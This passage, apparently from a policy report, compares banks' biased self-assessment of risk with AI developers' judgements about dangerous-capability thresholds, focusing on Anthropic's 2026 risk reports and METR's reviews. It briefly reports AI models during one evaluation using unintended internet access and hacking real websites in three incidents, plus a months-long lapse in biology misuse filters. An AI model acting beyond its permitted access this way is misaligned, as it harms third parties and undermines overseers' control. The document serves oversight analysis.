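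Both supervisors could have refused approval or attached conditions. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows the same failure, because a verifier must report an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Commerce Secretary does not have to act on the report.

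## Do financial firms shade their own estimates?

Whether outsiders need the final say depends partly on how often self-assessment goes wrong. If only dishonest managers shade their estimates, fraud law can deal with them, and regulators could leave most companies to judge their own risks. If ordinary firms also shade theirs, even under supervision and without committing a crime, good character is a much weaker safeguard.

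The Enron case can't settle this question, because investigators examined the company's accounts in detail only after it collapsed. Economists have therefore studied banks in normal operation, comparing their risk estimates with actual defaults, with other banks' estimates and with trading losses.

### German banks' estimates of default

When Germany adopted the Basel II rules in 2007, banks that wanted to use their own risk models switched one loan portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, the same bank therefore estimated risk both for loans where the estimate determined how much capital it needed and for loans where the estimate had no effect on capital.

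Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this transition to look for bias. They studied loans of at least €1.5 million in the German central bank's credit register from 2008 to 2012. Their sample included 1,603 banks, of which 45, mostly large ones, had adopted their own models.

These 45 banks estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. When the estimates didn't affect capital, they were about right in the first year and slightly too pessimistic afterwards. When the estimates did affect capital, they averaged 1.8%, while the actual default rate was between 2.1% and 3.0%, depending on the year. These estimates were too low throughout the sample, which covered both a downturn and a recovery, so bad luck with the economy is not a good explanation.

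Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same company in the same year, because the two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two banks, and only one has switched the portfolio containing its loan to its own model. Both banks are estimating the same probability of default, because a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. The banks may honestly disagree, but across thousands of borrowers, the one that saves capital by estimating low should not consistently give the lower estimate.

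Banks' risk estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital than when they did not, even after adjusting for some banks being more optimistic than others. For a typical borrower, correcting the difference would raise the required capital from €5.19 to around €6 per €100 of unsecured loan.

The bias was also larger where it saved more capital. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in a low default estimate saves much more capital than the same cut in a high one. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%, nearly nine times as high. Among the quarter they rated riskiest, actual defaults were only about 1.2 times the estimate. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

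Some of this has an innocent explanation. Companies tend to borrow from whichever bank offers the best terms, and that is often the bank whose model happens to be too optimistic about them. A bank could then underestimate the risk of many of its loans without anyone shading a number. This would also explain why estimates were worst for loans made just after the reform.

But it doesn't explain why banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year. It also doesn't fit the interest rates, which averaged 8.8% on the loans whose risk the banks understated and 7.9% on the others. This suggests that the banks knew which loans were riskier. The interest rates are weaker evidence than the defaults, because the researchers had to infer them from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

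Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. A bank could not change an approved model without permission, but its staff had some discretion over the inputs, such as their opinion of a company's management. They could lower a risk estimate by leaving out a doubt. Estimates for existing borrowers did not suddenly fall when a portfolio switched to the new rules. A sudden fall would have attracted attention.

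Supervisors had approved all of these models, but that did not stop banks from understating risk by a quarter. This was because the supervisors examined the models one at a time, which made a small bias hard to distinguish from chance, and did not see the interest rates.

### Several banks rating the same loan

Large companies often borrow through syndicated loans, which are each shared by a group of banks. Each bank separately estimates the chance that the borrower will default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, collected such estimates from 15 large banks that reported to American regulators between 2010 and 2013. Their data cover 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers.

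They compared each bank's estimate with the median for every loan that at least two of these banks had rated. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it. If the median estimate for a borrower was 1%, the first bank would typically report 0.75% and the second 1.69%.

Banks with less capital reported lower risk, which suggests that differences of this size reflect bias and not just the difficulty of predicting default. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its default estimates were on average 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7%.

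Lowering a default estimate can save a bank a lot of capital. For an average loan, cutting the estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% lets the bank count the loan at 75% of its value instead of 90%. Under the 8% minimum capital requirement, the bank then needs $6.00 of capital per $100 lent instead of $7.20.

Plosser and Santos tested several other explanations:

- Some banks may simply be bolder than others, and so hold less capital and worry less about borrowers. But the same bank also reported lower risk at times when its own capital was lower.
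- Badly run banks may have both little capital and poor models. But incompetence should produce errors in both directions.
- Banks short of capital may pick only the loans they think are safe. But the pattern was even stronger for new loans among the banks that had arranged them, which had fees and a client relationship to consider and so were less free to pick.

Among banks with little capital, the default estimates given to regulators did a worse job of explaining the interest rates the banks charged. These banks seem to have priced loans using information they left out of the estimates.

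Unlike the German study, this one compares banks only with each other, not with actual defaults, so it can't show whether the low estimates were too low or the high ones too high. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital. When Plosser and Santos used each bank's distance from its expected capital ratio instead of the ratio itself, the link was no longer statistically significant for the American banks alone.

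### Trading risk when capital is short

A bank can check an estimate of trading risk the next day, but it learns whether a loan estimate was right only after a year or more. Banks usually report trading risk as value at risk, or VaR, the loss they expect to exceed only rarely. A daily VaR of $50 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in 100.

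Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often banks lost more than their reported VaR, using 497 quarterly reports from 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank that reports its VaR accurately should average 0.63 such losses, known as exceptions, per quarter.

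This test separates taking risk from understating it. A bank that makes riskier trades should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day in 100. If its losses exceed VaR more often when it is short of capital, greater risk-taking alone can't be the reason.

Begley and colleagues found that a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity led to 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, about three times the usual total. They estimate that a bank in this position was understating its risk by roughly 20%. The effect almost doubled when the bank's share price had recently fallen by 5% or more, a drop that makes it harder to raise money from investors.

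The financial crisis complicates these results. It reduced banks' capital and made their models fail at the same time, so an honest bank with an outdated model could show the same pattern. The researchers compared banks within the same quarter to remove shocks that hit all of them, but some banks may have been worse prepared than others.

They therefore used the threshold at which penalties begin. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year faces no penalty. From the fifth, regulators examine its model more closely and can demand more capital. A bank that already has four exceptions after three quarters will probably have a fifth anyway, so it has less reason to be careful.

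Banks in that position averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks that could still expect to avoid the penalty. This difference deserves less weight than the main result because the first group had only 24 quarterly observations, and a bank with several recent exceptions may simply have a bad model. Begley and colleagues reply that a model's quality is unlikely to change sharply between three exceptions and four, whereas the incentive does.

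### Evidence that banks are often cautious

The same data partly support trusting firms to judge themselves. Over the whole period, the banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, slightly fewer than accurate estimates would produce. From 2002 to 2006 they averaged only 0.09, so they were reporting more risk than they needed to. An earlier study by Berkowitz and O'Brien, which Begley and colleagues cite, likewise found that six large American banks overstated their trading risk between 1998 and 2000.

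In Germany, the banks with the most capital, those with capital ratios above 16.7%, did not understate the risk of their loans either. Their estimates were higher than actual default rates. Larger banks also understated risk less than smaller ones that used the same approach.

So these banks didn't always shade their estimates, and a regulator who looked only at averages might have found little wrong. But from 2007 to 2009 exceptions rose to 1.52 a quarter, more than twice the expected number. Markets were unusually calm in the years before, so some of the banks' apparent caution was probably luck. Anyone who relied on the record up to 2006 would have trusted the banks most just before their estimates failed.

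### How JPMorgan halved its measured risk

Statistics can show that a bank's estimates lean one way, but not much about how people inside the bank arrive at them. The best account of that is a detailed report on JPMorgan Chase, published in March 2013 by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades by its Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested its spare deposits. Traders in London had built up an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default.

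In January 2012 the office's VaR exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. The office could have reduced its position, but it had been developing a new VaR model, which the bank approved at the end of the month. The office's VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the traders kept adding to the position.

JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility the model measured. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

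The formula seems to have been an honest mistake. But the office wanted a lower number, and its staff had pressed the bank's model reviewers to finish quickly. The inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers hurried and may have overlooked flaws as a result. A mistake that doubled the VaR would surely have been found much sooner, because the traders would have looked for it.

The traders also had some freedom in valuing the position, because dealers quoted a range of prices for these contracts. The office had normally used a value near the middle, but as losses grew, the traders moved towards the end of the range that made the losses look smaller.

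Suppose dealers quote between $99 and $101 for a contract that a bank owns. A trader who records $100.80 instead of $100 can defend the figure because it is within the range dealers quoted. On a $50 billion position, the difference is $400 million.

One trader kept a spreadsheet of the gap between the office's marks and the middle of the price range. On March 16, the office reported a loss of $161 million for the year so far. Using prices at the middle of the range, the loss would have been $593 million. The bank had a separate team to check traders' prices, but it was understaffed and accepted most of the marks because they fell within its tolerances. In July, JPMorgan cut its reported first-quarter net income by $459 million.

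JPMorgan paid about $920 million to American and British regulators and admitted breaking US securities law. Prosecutors charged two of the traders with hiding losses. They dropped the case in 2017 because they no longer trusted their main witness, and no court ever decided whether these marks were fraudulent or merely generous.

### How AIG disagreed with its counterparties

JPMorgan's trading partners had noticed that its values were too favourable, because both parties to a derivative have to agree on what it is worth before either can demand collateral. The American insurer AIG had a larger dispute of the same kind in 2007.

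AIG's Financial Products unit had sold banks protection on nearly $80 billion of securities backed by mortgages and other debts. The unit thought it would almost certainly never have to pay out. But many of the contracts required AIG to post collateral if the securities lost enough market value, and by summer 2007 hardly anyone was trading them.

On July 27, 2007, Goldman Sachs asked AIG for $1.8 billion in collateral. AIG disputed Goldman's prices and posted $450 million two weeks later. By the end of November, after further demands, it had posted $2 billion. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report describes the dispute at length.

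A counterparty also has an interest in the value it quotes. Goldman received more collateral when it quoted a lower price, and AIG could point out that some other dealers quoted higher prices. The disagreement was a reason to examine AIG's figures more closely, but it did not prove them wrong.

In December 2007 AIG told investors that it had lost roughly $1.5 billion on the contracts. It calculated this figure by starting from estimated prices for the securities and then making what it called a negative basis adjustment. AIG argued that protection on a security was worth less than the fall in the security's price implied, because the price also reflected how hard the security was to sell. This can be true, but AIG had no reliable market data to show how large the difference was, and the adjustment it chose removed $3.6 billion of losses.

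In February 2008 AIG admitted that it could not support the adjustment. Without it, the loss would have been about $5.1 billion. AIG's auditor found a material weakness in the company's controls over these valuations. The loss for all of 2007 was $11.5 billion. That September, when AIG could no longer meet demands for collateral, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

At least one employee might have questioned the values earlier. Joseph St. Denis, an accountant AIG had hired to strengthen the unit's accounting, resigned in the autumn of 2007. He told a congressional committee that the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, had kept him away from the valuations for fear that he would "pollute the process". The unit paid its staff about 30% of its profits. The Justice Department investigated Cassano and closed the case in 2010 without bringing charges.

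### How Infinity Q altered an outside model

Infinity Q ran a mutual fund with thousands of ordinary investors and a hedge fund for institutions. Both held swaps that paid out based on how sharply a price or index moved. The swaps were private contracts with no exchange price, so Infinity Q told investors that an independent pricing service valued some of them.

The service supplied the software, but the firm's founder, James Velissaris, could change what went into it. According to the SEC, he altered the code, entered terms he knew were wrong, chose models that could not value the swaps properly, and picked whichever value of a key input suited him. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2022), alleged that this produced false gains on hundreds of swaps.

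Infinity Q reported that its mutual fund gained 8.95% in the first three months of 2020, when markets fell at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The fund's benchmark index lost 8.98%. The reported gain attracted hundreds of millions of dollars in new investment. The SEC alleged that by September 2020 the two funds were overvalued by more than $1 billion. Since 2019, Velissaris had received at least $26.9 million in fees to which he was not entitled.

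There were signs that the values were false. The two funds sometimes reported different values for the same swap, and some of the mutual fund's values were mathematically impossible. The banks on the other side of the swaps valued them very differently. The SEC alleged that Velissaris forged trade documents to convince the auditor that the funds' values were reasonable. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud in November 2022 and received a 15-year prison sentence in April 2023.

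In the Infinity Q case, there was no honest disagreement to separate from bias. The case is useful because the firm appeared to have outsourced its valuations, which are risky for a firm to do itself. An outside model gives little protection if the firm chooses the inputs, and calling the valuations "independent" may make investors less careful.

### When bias grows

Ordinary firms do shade their estimates, even under close supervision, and fraud is only the extreme case. But some banks' estimates were accurate or too cautious, so it matters why banks differed.

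The clearest influence on firms' estimates is what the firm or its staff stand to gain. In all three studies, banks understated risk more when they had less capital. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, by Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, found related behaviour after European regulators pressed banks to strengthen their capital in 2011. Banks reported substantially more regulatory capital by changing discretionary adjustments, but their equity did not rise to match and their risk did not fall. At AIG and Infinity Q, the people who produced the values earned more when the values were favourable.

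Bias also grows when the inputs are harder to check. Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates was much weaker for publicly traded borrowers, about which outsiders know more. In Germany, Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk less for the few companies that had an outside credit rating. A supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the rating, so a low estimate was more likely to stand out. AIG could make its adjustment because trading had almost stopped, leaving few market prices to check it against.

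A firm that can choose its own method has another way to lower its risk estimate. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported trading risk varied systematically with the type of simulation a bank used and how many years of data it included. Banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. Each choice may be defensible by itself, which makes the bias hard to prove.

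German banks could choose between a basic approach, in which they estimated only the chance of default, and an advanced one, in which they also estimated how much they would lose in a default. Banks that used the advanced approach needed less capital for their loans but lost more on them. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the differences were not statistically significant when the researchers compared loans to the same borrowers. Still, it counts against the idea that rigid rules caused the errors and that banks would have been more accurate with more freedom.

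Discretion did little harm where firms had little motive to shade their estimates. The best-capitalised German banks used models under the same rules and still made cautious estimates. A firm's record in good times may therefore be a poor guide to how it will use its discretion when an honest estimate would cost it money.

The evidence on internal challenge comes mainly from the cases, since the bank studies did not measure it. JPMorgan's price checkers accepted values that favoured the traders. AIG kept a sceptical accountant out of the valuation process. The SEC charged a member of Infinity Q's valuation committee over an alleged failure to respond properly to multiple warning signs, and accused Velissaris of writing minutes for committee meetings that never took place. These firms drew public attention because their estimates failed. When a colleague objects in time and the firm corrects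 the number, there is usually no scandal to investigate, so the cases can't show how often internal challenge works.

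## Do AI developers shade their own threshold judgements?

Economists had data on thousands of loans and could see which borrowers defaulted, so they could show that banks shade their risk estimates. AI developers have made only a few close threshold judgements, and it often remains unclear whether they were right. The evidence therefore comes from individual cases, mostly at Anthropic. In each case it helps to ask whether the company would have reached the same answer if it had no stake in it.

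### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Its tests had become too easy to determine this. The model reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set, Anthropic could rule out entry-level ability if the model scored below 0.6, but it scored 0.613.

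Anthropic published these results but based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought the model met this threshold, and it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

A score of 0.613 did not prove that the model was as good as a researcher. The test's designer had set the 0.6 threshold by judgement, and staff gave sensible reasons for doubt, such as the model's inability to manage a vague, week-long task on its own. Still, once the test no longer supported the favourable answer, Anthropic relied on opinions, which are easier to influence. Those opinions also varied a lot, with staff estimating that the model had raised their productivity by anything from 30% to 700%.

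METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. One was that the most reassuring answer available to staff was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, the result would have looked the same.

The survey's wording may also have nudged respondents towards a reassuring answer. Anthropic told them that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. It put the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

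Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, and four of them then said the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the worrying answers biases the result even if every conversation is fair, because some of the other 11 may also have misread the question and nobody checked with them.

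METR also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow. A model could be dangerous before it completely replaced anyone, because it could speed up progress enormously by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic was therefore probably right about Opus 4.6, but it could easily have cleared a more dangerous model using the same survey.

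### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By July the threshold had changed, and Anthropic had to judge whether its models could replace all of its research staff, or whether AI had helped double the pace of progress.

The models clearly fell short of the first condition. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new test of whether a model can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The company's best internal model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%.

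The second condition was much closer to being met. In its August 14 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported.

Anthropic was more open about its doubts in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

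The public statement was true, and Anthropic could defend it as its best guess, but Anthropic had rounded in its own favour. Nobody can measure the speed of research to within 1.5%, and someone who read only the public version might have imagined a figure of 1.3 or 1.5.

The rounding mattered because crossing the threshold is one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review. But Anthropic invited METR to review the section anyway, which is how people outside the company learned of the 1.97 figure.

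METR concluded in November that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, but it still agreed that catastrophic risk was low. Both findings can hold because Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning. Anthropic worries most about a year in which advances in AI research speed up further advances and the effective scale of AI grows by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion. Missing the warning by a few weeks in July would not have caused a catastrophe, but it would have left less time to prepare.

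### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR also measured the acceleration for itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on October 29, and they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For its main estimate, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

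AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2.

The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had published lower figures in its system cards and that adding recent internal models raised the estimate.

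| Estimate | Anthropic's progress as a multiple of its earlier rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | Brinsa |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 | Mowshowitz |
| System card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 | Mowshowitz |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Bot Mutiny |
| METR, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | Bot Mutiny |
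| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |

METR offers two explanations for the much lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would probably exaggerate the acceleration since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR judges overall that progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

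Much of the evidence behind this judgement is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that many of the unpublished findings had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the threshold has already been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also calculates how much faster researchers would have to be for this to be true. AI progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.

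Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and their computing power matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the labour. Doubling that rate takes 4 times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

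The two numbers are surprisingly close, but the second is again based on self-reports. METR (2026) surveyed people about their AI use in May and gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of the gains they reported, even though the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times.

Earlier public evidence did not contradict Anthropic. The company had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Starting from that figure, METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred in July that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though some METR colleagues disagreed. By Cotra's formula, doubling labour makes algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast, so overall progress could still have been much less than twice as fast.

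People with no stake in Anthropic's judgement also expected less acceleration than METR found. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to speed up progress much. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So if Anthropic's July estimate was slightly too low, that is only weak evidence of bias.

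The order of events in November is harder to interpret. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus early that month that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5, and Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later. METR's publication may have hurried the decision, or the company may have been about to make it anyway.

### A narrower definition of dangerous help

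A developer can also keep a model below a threshold by changing the threshold. Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new weapons that could do far more damage. In April 2026, the higher threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" people such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments. Anthropic later narrowed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

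The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that possible uplift might have been enough to cross the threshold.

A model might halve the project time of a team that already employs every specialist it needs. The model would help the team significantly without substituting for a missing specialist, so it could meet the old definition but not the new one.

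There is a good case for the narrower wording. AI now speeds up almost all intellectual work, so a threshold that counts any significant help may soon cover every capable model and stop identifying the most dangerous ones. Mowshowitz criticises the change but worries mainly about AI that lets people do things they otherwise could not, and accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable scenario to focus on.

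But Mowshowitz objects that the new definition leaves out other routes to the same harm. Anthropic has argued that its models' poor strategic judgement limits what an attacker could learn from a single exchange. Mowshowitz replies that an attacker may already have a strategy and be stuck on one step. A model that solves this step could be dangerous even if it is a poor substitute for an expert.

The timing is suspicious whichever side is right. Anthropic narrowed the definition when its models were close to meeting the old one, much as JPMorgan approved a new risk model when its traders had exceeded their limit. A change that benefits a company may still be an improvement, but the company should need stronger reasons than usual to make it. Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous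 but technically below the threshold.

Anthropic's safeguard decisions give a mixed picture. It put very strict filters on biology questions for its most capable models, so it did not treat those models as harmless. But this year it loosened the biology safeguards on one public model.

The threshold for automated research changed too. In February Anthropic compared its model with an entry-level researcher, but the July definition dropped that comparison. According to Mowshowitz, by August substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers were saying that AI could potentially replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic would then have found it much harder to answer no to the February question. Still, the change did not protect the company for long, since it declared the doubling condition met in November.

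### Eleven months without filters

Some errors favour a developer without anyone intending it. In May 2025 Anthropic began running automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026 these filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have kept out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

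The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the filters and the logs that would have shown the filters were off.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used one of its models to search every message sent in those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors tried to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly worrying misuse.

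Anthropic had published its February Risk Report while the filters were still off, and had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August it raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also warned that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

This seems to have been an honest mistake, but mistakes that weaken a safeguard go unnoticed for longer than mistakes that make it too strict. If the setting had blocked every conversation, 50,000 contractors would have noticed on the first day. Because it blocked nothing, it caused nobody any trouble and stayed in place for eleven months. The error in JPMorgan's spreadsheet went uncorrected for a similar reason.

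Mowshowitz points to another case, in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its old tests. Undiscovered mistakes are therefore likely to make a developer's models look safer than they are, even if its staff are sincere.

Still, Anthropic published the gap and corrected its own rating, which counts in its favour. Someone who wanted to make the company look safe could have fixed the setting and said nothing. The August report moderately reassured Mowshowitz, who had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them. His reassurance assumes that the company did not leave out the worst mistakes.

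### Judgements that went against the developer

Developers have also chosen the stricter answer when they could have defended a more convenient one. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it ran a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set the threshold for stricter safeguards at 2.8 times, but it applied them anyway.

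Opus 4 was below the threshold, and every plan contained a critical failure. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. This was sensible given the 63% score's margin of error of 13 percentage points, which meant the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 2 to 3.

OpenAI treated doubt the same way in August 2026, when it strengthened its protections for GPT-6 Astra and accepted a delay without waiting for proof that the model had Critical cyber ability. Neither decision looks like one made by a company that always picks the convenient answer.

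In its August Risk Report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company did so because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior people at the company had disagreed about whether to raise the estimate.

This last decision is weaker evidence than the other two. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and was inclined to call the risk medium. A company can switch between these ratings without delaying anything. The safeguards on Opus 4 and the delay to Astra required real work, so they are better evidence of how a developer behaves when caution is burdensome.

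### When a high rating is good for business

A bank has little to gain from overstating the risk of its loans, since a higher estimate only increases the capital it needs. But when an AI developer finds that its model has a dangerous ability, the finding also serves as advertising for it. A model that can break into well-defended computers can probably help defend them, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research may get ahead of its competitors.

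In its first prospectus, Anthropic claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies such AI as the core of the business plan in the prospectus. When Anthropic announced in November, days before the share sale, that it had met the research threshold, it was giving a safety warning but also telling investors that the plan was working.

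A strict rating does not always show restraint. A developer's claims about a model's ability are worth separating from its claims about the danger, because the most profitable model is extremely capable and quite safe. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic played down the danger considerably in the prospectus while presenting its mission as important. A developer with this incentive might report high ability accurately, or even exaggerate it, and understate only the remaining risk.

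The burdens that follow a rating are again the best guide to whether the developer shaded it. OpenAI could have praised Astra's abilities in a launch announcement without limiting access to them or adding checks that interrupt customers' work. Marketing alone does not explain the Critical rating, because OpenAI accepted those burdens.

### Why most of the evidence concerns Anthropic

Anthropic has been the most open developer and has supplied the most evidence against itself. We know about nearly all the mistakes described here because it published them or let METR look for them. It reported the score of 0.613, described the gap in its filters and gave METR the private figures that led to the 1.97.

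Other developers may judge their models no better, since the number of mistakes on record depends partly on how much each developer discloses. If two developers each make ten mistakes, and one publishes eight while the other publishes one, the first looks eight times as careless. In August The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards.

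Google and Meta have given outsiders some access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which they took part with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in which METR studied the risk from misaligned AI agents that the companies used internally. The pilot is useful, but a common assessment of one danger does not show whether Google DeepMind or Meta made fair judgements about their own thresholds. To check that, an outsider would need to compare a developer's public conclusions with its private ones, as METR did at Anthropic.

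xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was not one of the four participants. Mowshowitz recalls Musk saying some months ago that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. If that is accurate, it raises a different worry from bias, since a company needs people to examine its models before they can reach a judgement at all.

### Comparing developers with banks

Banks shaded their estimates most when they were short of capital. A developer is in a similar position when its model approaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's policy lists four protections it plans to complete by the time its models reach the research threshold, including much stronger security and full logs of all critical AI development. Mowshowitz judged in August that the company was not close to finishing all of them. If Anthropic had declared then that its models had crossed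 the threshold, it would have been behind its own plan.

By contrast, Anthropic had its stricter weapons safeguards ready when it released Opus 4, so a cautious judgement was less of a burden. The company was stricter when it was prepared, as we would expect from the bank studies. But two cases are very weak evidence, and in November Anthropic declared the research threshold met, although it then had investors to inform and METR's findings were public.

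The leading developers have not yet come under much financial strain. By October Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Like the best-capitalised German banks, it may be cautious because it has plenty of capital. A developer that was falling behind and running out of cash might judge its models differently.

Bias at banks also grew where outsiders could check less. Anthropic made its most cautious judgement about Opus 4, for which it had a controlled trial and a numerical threshold. Its judgements about automated research and new weapons were more favourable, and for these it relied on staff opinions, an estimate nobody outside could reproduce, and a definition it had just rewritten. This fits the pattern in finance, but it may only mean that these dangers are harder to measure, which would make anyone's judgements about them less reliable.

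Internal challenge worked better at Anthropic than at AIG. Anthropic staff who wanted a higher misalignment rating persuaded the company, whereas AIG had kept a sceptical accountant away from the valuations. Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to review the draft report for omissions. Claude was an odd choice of reviewer because the report was about Claude models, and its review took only 24 minutes.

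The review found the draft candid and largely faithful, but it judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It agreed that some would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been time, but it released the report without doing so.

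## Does an auditor the firm pays or admits report honestly?

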